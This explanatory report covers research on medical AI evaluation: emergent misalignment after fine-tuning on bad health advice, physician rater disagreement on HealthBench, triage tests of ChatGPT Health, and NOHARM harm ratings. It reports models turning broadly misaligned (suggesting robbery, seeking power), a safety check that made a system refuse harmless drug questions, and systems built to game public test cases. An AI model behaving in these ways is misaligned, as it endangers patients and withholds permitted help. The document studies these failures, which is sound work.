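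For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o generate 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question, the model also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. An obviously wrong health answer might tell someone never to see a doctor, while the subtly wrong answers contained more technical detail and were harder to recognize as wrong. The team then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers.

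The copies that had learned from wrong answers began to misbehave on unrelated questions. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, one suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. Copies that had learned from correct answers did not behave like this. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misbehavior than obviously wrong ones, which is worrying because raters are more likely to miss subtle errors.

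Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) counts misbehavior as emergent misalignment only if it appears outside the subject of the training, which excludes a model that learns from bad medical advice and then gives more of it. Wang and colleagues' test does not fully fit this definition for the health data, because 10 of its 44 questions were about health. The other 34 covered topics such as politics, power and making money.

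Another experiment by the same team comes closer to what happens when a company rewards wrong answers. The researchers trained o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, using a model grader designed to reward inaccurate answers. A reward contains much less information than a full example answer because it only scores the model's answer. The models still became misaligned in many of the subjects tested. Only the model trained on health questions never learned to satisfy its grader fully.

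The researchers also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into about two million features, and compared these before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", had an especially strong effect. Raising it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and lowering it made the misaligned copies behave better. The model may therefore learn not only false facts from the wrong answers, but also to respond like the kind of character who would give them.

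The apparent reason for a wrong answer may matter. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which training on insecure computer code made a model misbehave broadly, while the same code had little effect when the examples presented it as educational. An answer that omits the lower lisinopril dose for patients on a diuretic looks like an honest mistake, so a model might not learn a malicious character from it. The result for subtly wrong answers is evidence against this, but the researchers generated those answers to be wrong, and every example in the set was wrong.

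The best evidence on ordinary errors comes from Wang and colleagues, who also fine-tuned models on data that people had produced naturally. Broad misalignment appeared only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Ordinary human mistakes therefore seem much less likely than deliberately bad advice to cause misbehavior outside medicine.

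### How much bad advice it takes

In later experiments, Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying the harmful share from none to all of it. He tested, among other things, whether the models sought extra power for themselves and whether they complied with harmful requests. Llama 3.1, which doesn't reason before answering, got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Qwen3.5, which does reason first, seemed unaffected until the share reached 90%, but with its reasoning switched off, it also got steadily worse. A company that tested such a model only with reasoning on could miss the change, which matters because some operators turn reasoning off to save money.

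In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two small models on data that was half bad advice and half ordinary chat. Both models showed negligible misalignment after training on bad medical advice. Of the six combinations of model and subject, only a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice showed a clear effect, with misaligned behavior 18% of the time. Mixing in ordinary chat appears to be fairly effective at counteracting the bad advice.

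*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) is the most direct test of how training on wrong health answers affects a model's later health answers, but it is hard to rely on. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 answers, of which between 10% and 90% were correct. The quality of the model's health answers rose sharply when the correct share went from 10% to 25%, then leveled off. According to the abstract, having 10% to 25% wrong data dramatically harms performance, but the results section describes the same effect as insignificant. Two of the three authors also work for Invisible Technologies, which sells training data and so benefits if customers worry about data quality.

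The harm from approving wrong answers may depend on which answers they are, as well as on their share of the training data. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) looks for the training examples that cause emergent misalignment. If a few examples cause most of the misalignment, a rule such as "keep wrong answers below 10%" would be unreliable.

The format of the advice also seems to matter. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares the changes that different kinds of bad data cause inside a model, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. In Olmo, bad medical and bad financial advice scored 0.77, but bad medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. When the researchers formatted the medical advice as code, the change it caused in a Qwen model scored only 0.46 against the change caused by the original advice. The advice format may explain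 part of the effect, and answers to patients nearly always have that format.

Researchers disagree about how common the problem is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and the effect was concentrated in models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Kaplan's models were far smaller and still changed, perhaps because his method can detect shifts of a few percentage points. Stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases while keeping over 90% of what the model had learned about its task. This helps little if the task itself was giving wrong medical advice, because the model learns the task before it starts to misbehave elsewhere.

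Good behavior before fine-tuning doesn't seem to protect a model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes four models whose pretraining included different kinds of text about AI, with one seeing extra examples of AI behaving well. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice, or bad advice about extreme sports.

### One wrong dose among many good answers

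Ordinary rating errors would make up a far smaller share of training than in any of these experiments. Suppose a tenth of a company's comparisons concern health, and a tenth of those pair a correct answer with a more polished wrong one. Hurried raters choose the wrong answer in 56% of these pairs, or about one in 180 of all comparisons. The results from Kaplan and from Ouyang and colleagues don't show what effect such a small share has, but the chat data in *Activation Oracles* suggests that the other 179 comparisons would make broad misbehavior unlikely.

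Thousands of good ratings about recipes or spreadsheets would do little for the patient who asks about lisinopril, because the reward gap between the two lisinopril answers depends mostly on how raters compare similar answers. If most raters missed the lower dose for patients on a diuretic, the model could leave it out even if it behaved well in every other way.

The known repair has the same limit. Wang and colleagues took a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on harmless examples. The misbehavior was gone after about 200 examples. Harmless data worked even when it was unrelated to the original problem, which makes it convenient for fixing a model's general conduct. But a wrong starting dose is a specific error about one drug, and someone has to notice it before correcting it.

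## OpenAI's physician raters and how often they disagree

A physician is more likely than a contractor with no medical training to notice a wrong dose. OpenAI has physicians write rubrics and judge health answers, and it has published enough of their judgements for outsiders to measure how often the physicians disagree.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI released HealthBench, its test of health conversations, in 2025. It built the test with 262 physicians who have practiced in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Each of the test's 5,000 conversations has its own rubric, with an average of about ten criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* lists five categories of criteria: accuracy, completeness, communication, understanding of context, and following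 instructions.

Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for harmful content. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, marks each criterion as met or not met. The score is the points earned divided by the total of the positive points.

Suppose the rubric for the lisinopril question gives 8 points for the warning about swelling, 5 for the lower starting dose for patients on a diuretic, and 3 for mentioning the cough. It also subtracts 8 points for telling the patient to double the next dose after missing one. An answer that covers swelling and cough but tells the patient to double the dose would score (8 + 3 − 8) / 16, or 19%. Without the negative criterion, it would score 69%.

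OpenAI also had physicians grade answers to check the model grader. A physician read a conversation, an answer and one criterion, then marked whether the answer met the criterion. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as often as they agreed with each other, which is reassuring only if the physicians agreed often.

### How often physicians disagreed

Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians. The judgements cover 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer paired with one criterion. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, or about 6,600. Exactly two physicians judged 94% of the cases, so most disagreements were ties that nobody settled.

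Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time. Two people who marked it as met at random, at the same rate, would disagree in about 35% of cases. The physicians disagreed less often than that, but a rough kappa calculated from these figures is only about 0.36. Physicians in the study by Lyu and colleagues reached 0.47 on a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

Disagreement at this level is common elsewhere in medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists reached 75% concordance overall but only 48% on borderline cases of abnormal cells.

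The judgements used only 34 general criteria, on matters such as referring emergencies, asking for missing context and expressing uncertainty. Disagreement ranged from 19% for criteria about expressing uncertainty to 30% for those about asking for context. These figures don't measure how often physicians disagree about a number they could look up, such as the usual starting dose of lisinopril (10 mg or not), where they would probably agree more often.

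### Strict physicians, hard criteria and everything else

Borgohain and Mariathas used a statistical model to divide the variation in the verdicts into three parts:

| Source of variation | Share | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are stricter than others |
| Rubric item | 15.8% | Some criteria are harder to meet than others |
| Remainder | 81.8% | Everything else, including the particular answer |

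Differences between physicians account for a small share of the variation in grades. A share this size implies that about two thirds of physicians would mark between 69% and 82% of criteria as met if they all graded similar material. Removing the seven most extreme physicians' votes lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. A company would therefore gain little by dismissing unusually strict or lenient graders.

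Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remainder mainly as noise in how physicians judge particular cases. This overstates the noise, because their model has no separate term for the answer being judged. Suppose half of the answers warn about swelling and every physician notices which ones do. The verdicts would vary a great deal even though the physicians agreed, and nearly all of that variation would go into the remainder.

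The disagreement rate gives a better estimate. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, the average variance between physicians judging the same case is half the rate at which pairs disagree, or about 0.11. The total variance is about 0.18. Disagreement therefore accounts for roughly 60% of the variation, and more than 20 percentage points of the remainder come from differences between answers that physicians saw the same way. Sixty percent is still a large share, and neither strict physicians nor hard criteria explain much of it. The choice of criterion explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in disagreement.

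Criteria that called for a value judgement produced slightly more disagreement than factual ones. For example, "Gives appropriate dosing advice" is easier to disagree about than "gives 5 mg as the starting dose for patients on a diuretic." But the wording and length of criteria and answers together explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement, so more precise wording alone would not have removed most of the disagreement.

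It was also hard to predict which cases would divide physicians. The best prediction model, which used features such as answer length, ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. To decide which answers need a third physician, a company has to collect at least two verdicts and see whether they differ, because it can't rely on such a model.

Some of the disagreement may come from physicians who would grade the same case differently on another day. No physician in the data graded a case twice, so nobody can tell how much. In the biopsy research that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who saw a borderline slide again repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time.

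### Missing context matters more than medical uncertainty

The most useful result for anyone designing a rating task concerns the information in the question. Physicians had separately labeled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved, which gave Borgohain and Mariathas 8,526 cases to compare:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
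| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55. Genuine medical uncertainty made almost no difference (an odds ratio of 1.01), though the data are compatible with anything from an 18% decrease to a 25% increase in the odds. In a separate comparison, physicians disagreed in 35% of cases without enough context and 26% of cases with enough context.

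Physicians may disagree about an answer when the question leaves out details about the patient. If a patient asks for the usual starting dose of lisinopril without mentioning kidney disease or other medicines, one physician may accept "10 mg" and another may want the model to ask about diuretics first. Both know the same facts about the drug, but they assume different things about the patient. When the evidence itself is uncertain, they can still agree that a good answer should mention the uncertainty.

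The comparison is observational, and the groups may differ in other ways, including the criteria physicians applied to them. Missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so adding details to every question would still leave many disputes. But it is an easy improvement, because a company can add "I also take a diuretic" to a test question much more easily than it can find better physicians.

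### Why agreement says little about qualifications

Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed less when they graded questions in their own specialty. But they didn't know the physicians' specialties. A language model sorted the conversations into 26 medical fields, and they assumed that each physician's specialty was the field that physician had graded most often. On average, this field made up only 42% of a physician's cases. The method probably assigned many physicians the wrong specialty, which would hide a real effect. Borgohain and Mariathas also call the test underpowered.

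A test that measures agreement cannot show whether specialists grade more accurately, however well it is designed. Suppose 10 of 100 answers omit the lower lisinopril dose for patients with kidney impairment, and two general physicians miss all ten omissions and agree on every grade. If a kidney specialist replaces one of them and catches all ten, the ratings become more accurate, but agreement falls from 100% to 90%.

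HealthBench's rating data also can't show that physicians in general grade better than Google's contractors, because the data include no lay raters and no independent answer key, such as a drug label, to check the verdicts against. Other evidence makes it likely that physicians do grade better. In experiments by Shekar and colleagues, for example, lay readers rarely noticed inaccurate medical answers.

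The data show that a medical degree doesn't make one person's verdict reliable enough to settle a case. If a company keeps only one physician's verdict on each criterion, another physician would have disagreed more than a fifth of the time.

### HealthBench Professional and its physician baseline

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a harder test based on conversations between clinicians and chatbots. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's paper, describes 190 contributing physicians in 50 countries and three phases of review. One physician held the conversation, wrote a rubric and rated the model's answer from 1 to 7. Another checked whether the task was realistic and difficult and whether the rubric was good. A final adjudication phase settled ambiguities and confirmed the clinical content. At least three physicians examined every task, and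 525 of the 15,079 candidate tasks remained.

This addresses a weakness of the older rating data, where disagreements between two physicians could go unresolved. But three physicians can still make the same mistake about a dose, so the process would be stronger if someone also had to check each factual criterion against a drug label or guideline.

OpenAI also asked physicians to write their own answers. Each task went to a physician with relevant specialist training, who had no time limit and could use the internet and medical databases but not AI. GPT-5.4 then graded these answers and several models' answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, the physicians scored 43.7 out of 100, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and the same model inside ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0. ChatGPT for Clinicians is a free version with a medical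 search tool for verified US health professionals.

The gap depended heavily on the kind of work:

| Type of task | ChatGPT for Clinicians | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on patient care | 51.0 | 42.7 |
| Writing and documentation | 64.1 | 32.1 |
| Medical research | 67.0 | 56.3 |

The scores are low partly because of how OpenAI chose the tasks. It overrepresented difficult conversations by a factor of about 3.5, and about a third of the tasks came from physicians trying to make the models fail. On the difficult tasks from routine use, ChatGPT for Clinicians and the physicians were statistically tied.

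The physicians also had to satisfy rubrics they hadn't written, and the HealthBench data show that physicians can judge the same answer very differently. A specialist who knows the right dose and states it in one sentence can lose points for leaving out items the rubric's author wanted. This may be especially common in documentation, where a busy physician would write less. OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which discourages padding in long answers but doesn't help short ones. The scores are good evidence that ChatGPT for Clinicians covers more of what physicians ask for in a rubric, but weaker evidence that its facts are more accurate.

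Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, examined how stable the scores are, using a system made by their employer, TietAI, another medical AI company. The system scored 62.7 when GPT-5.4 graded it and 65.9 when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did. How the conversation was presented to the model mattered more. In 115 of the 525 tasks, the clinician asks a follow-up question, and a common testing program passes only the last message to the model. Including the whole conversation raised an earlier version's score by about 5 or 6 points, depending on the grader. Differences of this size could easily change the order of GPT-5.4 and the physicians, who were 4.4 points apart, but they are too small to explain ChatGPT for Clinicians' 15-point lead.

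They also added a check that stops the system from, for example, writing a leaflet that recommends loperamide to a patient with diarrhea and a fever, since the drug can be dangerous in some infections. When the check ran on every task instead of only on prescriptions and similar documents, the score fell by 13.8 points because the system began refusing harmless questions that mentioned a drug. The size of the drop is uncertain, since that trial covered only 50 tasks, and another change that seemed to add 3.4 points in 50 tasks lost 2.5 on the full set. The direction is plausible, though, because a check that prevents harmful drug advice can easily make the system withhold useful advice too.

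### What a 99.6% approval rate can show

Before releasing ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI had physician advisers try it in 6,924 conversations in their daily work. TechTarget quotes OpenAI as saying that "physicians rated 99.6% of responses as safe and accurate". If there was one rated response per conversation, the physicians rejected about 28 responses.

This figure is consistent with the score of 59.0 on HealthBench Professional. The advisers used the product for ordinary work, while the test is full of difficult cases. A safe and accurate answer can also miss many of the points in a rubric.

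An approval rate depends on how many errors the physicians notice. Assuming they never rejected a good response, the true rate of unsafe or inaccurate responses would be 0.8% if they noticed half of them and 4% if they noticed one in ten. OpenAI could estimate how many they miss by secretly including responses with known errors and reporting how many the physicians caught. It would also help to know how long they spent on each response and whether a second physician checked it.

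OpenAI ran a more demanding check on 355 examples. For each one, three physicians independently specified which sources an answer should cite. According to The Decoder, ChatGPT for Clinicians cited those sources more often than human physicians did. A correct citation gives readers a source to check, though the answer may still state the wrong dose.

Clinicians who use this product are also better able than patients to check its answers. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, they remain responsible for care decisions and should independently verify information "as appropriate". A pharmacist can check a strange lisinopril dose in a minute. The 99.6% figure would therefore be a poor estimate of how safe the answers are for patients, who ask different questions and may not recognize an error.

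### An independent test of ChatGPT Health

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate product for the public. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested how urgently it told people to seek care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 30 patient scenarios in two versions, one with symptoms alone and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They then varied the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend had offered a misleading opinion. This gave 16 variants of each of the 60 descriptions, and 960 responses.

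ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. Three physicians on the team had independently set the correct levels, using published guidelines. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.90, compared with roughly 0.36 for HealthBench. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. These physicians had full case descriptions, fixed categories and shared evidence, all of which make agreement easier.

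The main result was that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, or 52%. The 64 responses came from only four descriptions of two conditions. In 28 of the 33 errors, the patient was having an asthma attack that a rescue inhaler had not relieved. The other five involved diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. In another 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health never recommended too little urgency. The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general.

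The product also failed to respond reliably to suicidal thoughts. When a patient had thought about taking a lot of pills, it always showed a banner with a crisis line if the message contained only symptoms, but never if the message also included normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on the danger.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of" ChatGPT Health's "performance in real-world scenarios". The company told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients can answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access. Ramaswamy and colleagues had required one answer from a single message. They argue that this made the test easier, because real patients often leave out symptoms.

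### Retesting the same emergencies

A group in Australia examined whether the format of the test had affected the result. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the 60 descriptions to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in their region. They rewrote each description as a patient might phrase it, had a physician check the rewriting, and varied whether the model answered freely or chose one of the four levels. On the four emergency descriptions, the models recommended too little urgency at these rates:

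| Message | Form of the answer | Too little urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Original format, with a fixed choice | 17% |
| Original wording | Free text | 35% |
| Patient's wording | Free text | 50% |
| Patient's wording | One letter | 21% |

Although free text did worse, which seems to contradict OpenAI's objection, every answer counted as a failure in the patient-worded, free-text version included advice to get care soon, typically the same day. Many also included advice to go straight to the emergency department under certain conditions, such as a high ketone reading. Two model graders had to reduce this advice to one of four levels and labelled it "within 24 to 48 hours". About 60% of all free-text answers depended on information that the patient still had to provide, so a test that ends after one message leaves the advice incomplete.

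Fraile Navarro and colleagues blamed the format more strongly in an earlier version of the paper, based on a smaller test with different scenarios, but have since narrowed that claim. The models wrote a new answer in each format, so the experiment can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the graders scored it.

The asthma result depends on a medical judgement about whether the emergency department was the only acceptable choice for a patient who could still speak in full sentences. The physician who audited the retest did not think it was. If the auditor is right, most of ChatGPT Health's 33 errors were defensible. The three physicians who set the levels agreed closely with each other, but an outsider might still disagree with them.

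The ketoacidosis errors are harder to dismiss. ChatGPT Health identified the condition from the laboratory results, called it early or mild, and recommended waiting for an appointment in 5 of 16 responses. In the original format, all six models in the retest recommended the emergency department for this patient every time. OpenAI's objection about follow-up questions is weaker here because the message already contained the decisive results.

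Newer models may do better, but no published retest of ChatGPT Health with the same emergencies shows whether they do. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* used different questions, about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. None of these tests checked whether information about doses or side effects was correct. Ramaswamy and colleagues plan to extend their work to medication safety, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*.

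### Physician rubrics as training rewards

When developers use physician rubrics to train a model, as Lyu and colleagues did, disagreement among physicians can change what the model learns. A common training method makes an answer more likely if it scores above the average of the model's answers to the same question.

Suppose the lisinopril rubric gives 8 points for the swelling warning, 3 for the cough and 5 for "explains the starting dose appropriately". The model writes three answers. Answer A gives the lower dose for patients on a diuretic, answer B gives only 10 mg, and answer C warns about swelling but omits both the cough and the dose. Physicians disagree about whether B meets the dosing criterion:

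| Answer | Reward if 10 mg alone fails | Reward if 10 mg alone passes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.83 |

Training makes B less likely under the strict reading, where it scores below average, and more likely under the lenient reading, where it ties with A. If a model grader consistently uses the lenient reading, training consistently rewards leaving out the lower dose even though physicians disagree about it, and the final score does not record their disagreement.

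A more specific criterion, such as "gives 5 mg for patients on a diuretic", would fix this example. Where physicians still disagree, a developer could reduce the criterion's points, leave it out or have a specialist settle it. Given the finding about missing context, a developer could also reward the model for asking about kidney disease and other medicines before it gives a dose.

Graders would also need to handle conditional advice better than those in the triage retest did. If a grader marked "get seen today, and go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" as a failure, training could teach the model to send everyone with those symptoms to the emergency department. A grader that gave the same advice full marks even when the patient had already reported high ketones could reward the model for ignoring that reading.

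## NOHARM: specialists rate each recommendation for harm

The physicians who graded HealthBench answers applied general criteria and disagreed in more than a fifth of cases. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, latest version July 2026), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues had specialists rate specific actions instead, such as starting a particular antibiotic at a particular dose. The specialists rated how much a patient could be harmed if a model wrongly recommended the action or wrongly omitted it. NOHARM stands for Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine.

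### From a doctor's question to a list of actions

The cases began as electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist replies after reading the patient's records. Three physicians sampled a database of 4,356 consultations from 2023 and 2024 and picked 149 that were detailed and clinically significant. Physicians changed ages, laboratory values and other details so that nobody could identify the patients. Specialists then reviewed the cases, and all of a case's reviewers had to approve it. They adjusted the recommendations or added missing details in 61% of cases. This probably made later agreement easier, since missing context led the HealthBench physicians to disagree. The final set has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties.

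The team also needed a list of actions a doctor might take for each patient. They used eight language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to generate 17,278 good and bad actions. After merging similar ones and checking the rest by hand, the team had 4,249, or about 42 per case. Using models saved a lot of work, but if all eight left out an important action, it could be missing from the list, and no model would lose points for omitting it.

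Three board-certified physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action without seeing each other's ratings. The panel of 29 physicians produced 12,747 ratings, an average of about 440 per physician. Even at one minute per rating, that is more than seven hours of work each.

### A nine-point scale for benefit and harm

Researchers at RAND, a research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method in the 1980s to study whether doctors overused or underused medical procedures. Experts rate an action from 1 to 9 on whether its expected benefit outweighs its expected harm, ignoring cost. Ratings of 7 to 9 mean the action is appropriate, 4 to 6 uncertain, and 1 to 3 inappropriate. In the classic version, about nine experts read a summary of the evidence, rate individually, discuss their disagreements and rate again. NOHARM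 uses a lighter version, with panels of three working independently.

Wu and colleagues combined this scale with the World Health Organization's definitions of how severe a harm is. The further a rating is from 5, the worse the harm from getting that action wrong. For example, a primary care doctor might ask about a patient whose tongue swelled on lisinopril and who still needs treatment for high blood pressure. With invented ratings, the rubric could include:

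| Action | Three ratings | Harm if the model gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop lisinopril | 9, 9, 9 | Severe, if omitted |
| Start amlodipine, a different type of blood pressure drug | 8, 8, 8 | Moderate, if omitted |
| Check blood pressure again in two weeks | 7, 7, 7 | Mild, if omitted |
| Switch to enalapril, a close relative of lisinopril | 1, 1, 1 | Severe, if recommended |

A harm counts as severe only if all three physicians rate it severe. If one had given "stop lisinopril" an 8, omitting it would count as moderate. This rule prevents one unusually worried specialist from deciding the result, but it can cause a severe harm to be rated too low. If each physician recognized a truly severe harm 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three would recognize it 51% of the time.

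A model grader finds the actions in each answer and matches them to the rubric, and a second model checks the matches. In the overall score, a moderate harm weighs 8 times as much as a mild one, and a severe harm 24 times as much. The answer "stop lisinopril and take amlodipine or enalapril instead" covers 32 of the 33 points for appropriate actions (97%). Appropriate actions account for 32 of the 56 points for everything it recommends (57%). Its overall score is 72%, the harmonic mean of the two percentages, even though enalapril could make the patient's throat swell shut. The share of cases with at least one severe error is therefore a better measure of safety than the overall score.

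The scoring of doses is a weakness for checking medication answers. An answer with the right drug but a different dose or duration gets half credit. That is reasonable for seven days of an antibiotic instead of five, but a tenfold overdose could also get half credit unless the rubric lists it separately as harmful.

### How loose the 95.5% concordance is

Wu and colleagues report 95.5% concordance among the physicians, a much higher figure than the agreement on HealthBench, but their definition of concordance is lenient. They count three ratings as concordant if the highest and lowest are no more than two points apart, and they exclude actions in the uncertain range from the figure. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 are therefore concordant, even though one physician thinks omitting the action would cause mild harm and another thinks the harm would be severe. Three physicians who agreed only that an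 action was appropriate, and then picked 7, 8 or 9 at random, would always be concordant.

By a stricter measure, 84% of the time all three physicians gave the same rating, or two agreed and the third was one point away. Random choices among 7, 8 and 9 would meet this standard 56% of the time. But if physicians chose 8 for 60% of appropriate actions and split the rest evenly between 7 and 9, chance would produce 81%. The published percentages are therefore good evidence that the specialists agreed on what to do, but much weaker evidence that they agreed on how harmful a mistake would be.

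Agreement was also good on a simpler task, deciding whether an answer contained a given action. On 1,410 such judgements, physicians reached a weighted kappa of 0.78 with each other, and the model grader reached 0.80 with the physicians. (A weighted kappa gives partial credit for near agreement.)

### How often models risked severe harm

The latest version covers 20 general models and four clinical tools, which search medical literature before answering and are mainly for health professionals. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, list the share of cases in which each system's advice could have caused severe harm. These are some of the results, with the paper's figure for doing nothing:

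| System | Cases with potential for severe harm |
|---|---|
| AMBOSS LiSA (clinical tool) | 2.9% |
| Doximity Ask (clinical tool) | 4.8% |
| OpenEvidence (clinical tool) | 5.1% |
| Glass Health (clinical tool) | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.6% |
| Doing nothing | 37% |

Every model did better than doing nothing, and GPT-5.5 had about three quarters fewer cases with potential for severe harm. Small gaps between models are unreliable. The full test has 1,100 questions because each case also comes in ten versions with extra details that should not change the advice, but a model's answers to versions of the same case tend to be right or wrong together. By a rough calculation from the paper's figures, the 1,100 answers carry as much information as 116 to 183 independent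 ones. GPT-5.5's rate is therefore uncertain by four or five percentage points either way, and the four clinical tools are statistically tied.

The clinical tools' lead may depend on the test. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* summarizes a Nature Medicine study with the opposite ranking. In the study's realistic healthcare conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%. On NOHARM, general models did their best only when instructed to give a complete plan, while the clinical tools didn't need that instruction, so part of the gap may come from how thoroughly each product answers by default.

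ARISE, the research network behind NOHARM, runs a public leaderboard that new systems can join, the *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*. Several model graders score the answers, and people review the results before publication. Once specialists have rated the actions, a company can test each new version for roughly $125 to $400 per full run of a large model. Medscape, a medical information company, announced on 29 November 2026 that its Clarus model had scored 88.6% on NOHARM v2, compared with 86.2% for the best published competitor. This is the company's own account, and 88.6% is an overall score, so it does not mean that 11.4% of cases risked severe harm.

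The team released 30% of the cases in June 2026 and kept the rest private. To learn what cheating would look like, it then built two systems that exploited the public cases. Both did almost perfectly on those cases but clearly worse on the private ones. None of the evaluated models showed this pattern.

### Why raters miss omissions

*First, do NOHARM* gives an example of an error of commission. A woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion, preventive drugs and frequent monitoring. A lay rater could easily mistake Gemini's plan for careful medicine, but a specialist can at least see the dangerous recommendation in the response.

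*No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which uses a jury of language models instead of physician annotation, reports that omissions make up more than 80% of severe errors in the latest NOHARM results. The figure was 76.6% in an earlier version of NOHARM with 31 models.

Some of this comes from the test itself. In the earlier version, 64% of the severe errors made by a program that chose actions at random were also omissions. The model grader also often counts an action as omitted if the answer only implies it. For example, "Replace lisinopril with amlodipine" implies stopping lisinopril, but a strict grader could still record a severe omission. Many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the answer might do anyway but a patient might not.

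Even so, the result is a serious problem for anyone designing a rating task, because a rater who flawlessly checked every sentence of an answer against perfect sources would find fewer than 20 of every 100 severe errors. NOHARM solves this by having specialists decide what a good answer should contain before anyone grades it. The grader then only has to look for each item, as with Google's yes-or-no questions.

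Doximity's chief medical officer writes in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* (Phull, 2026) that the company instead has physicians continuously review its product's answers, and that their edits improve later ones. This review may help find omissions, as he argues, but a physician who reads a finished answer without a list of required actions can miss the same omissions other raters miss.

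Rewarding completeness can also encourage excessive care. In the earlier version of NOHARM, systems that included more of the essential actions also tended to recommend more actions of uncertain value (a correlation of −0.69 between completeness and restraint). The safest systems showed moderate restraint, and a rubric that gave points only for mentioning warnings would push a model below that level. In the latest version, a penalty for long answers hardly changed the ranking, so length alone does not explain why the best systems ranked highest.

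### Physicians with and without AI help

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study of 101 physicians in general fields such as internal medicine, family medicine and emergency medicine. Each physician wrote plans for six cases. For two cases they could use internet searches and reference works but no AI, for two they also had a chat assistant running GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything. The order varied between physicians, and the model grader scored all 606 plans against the specialists' rubrics.

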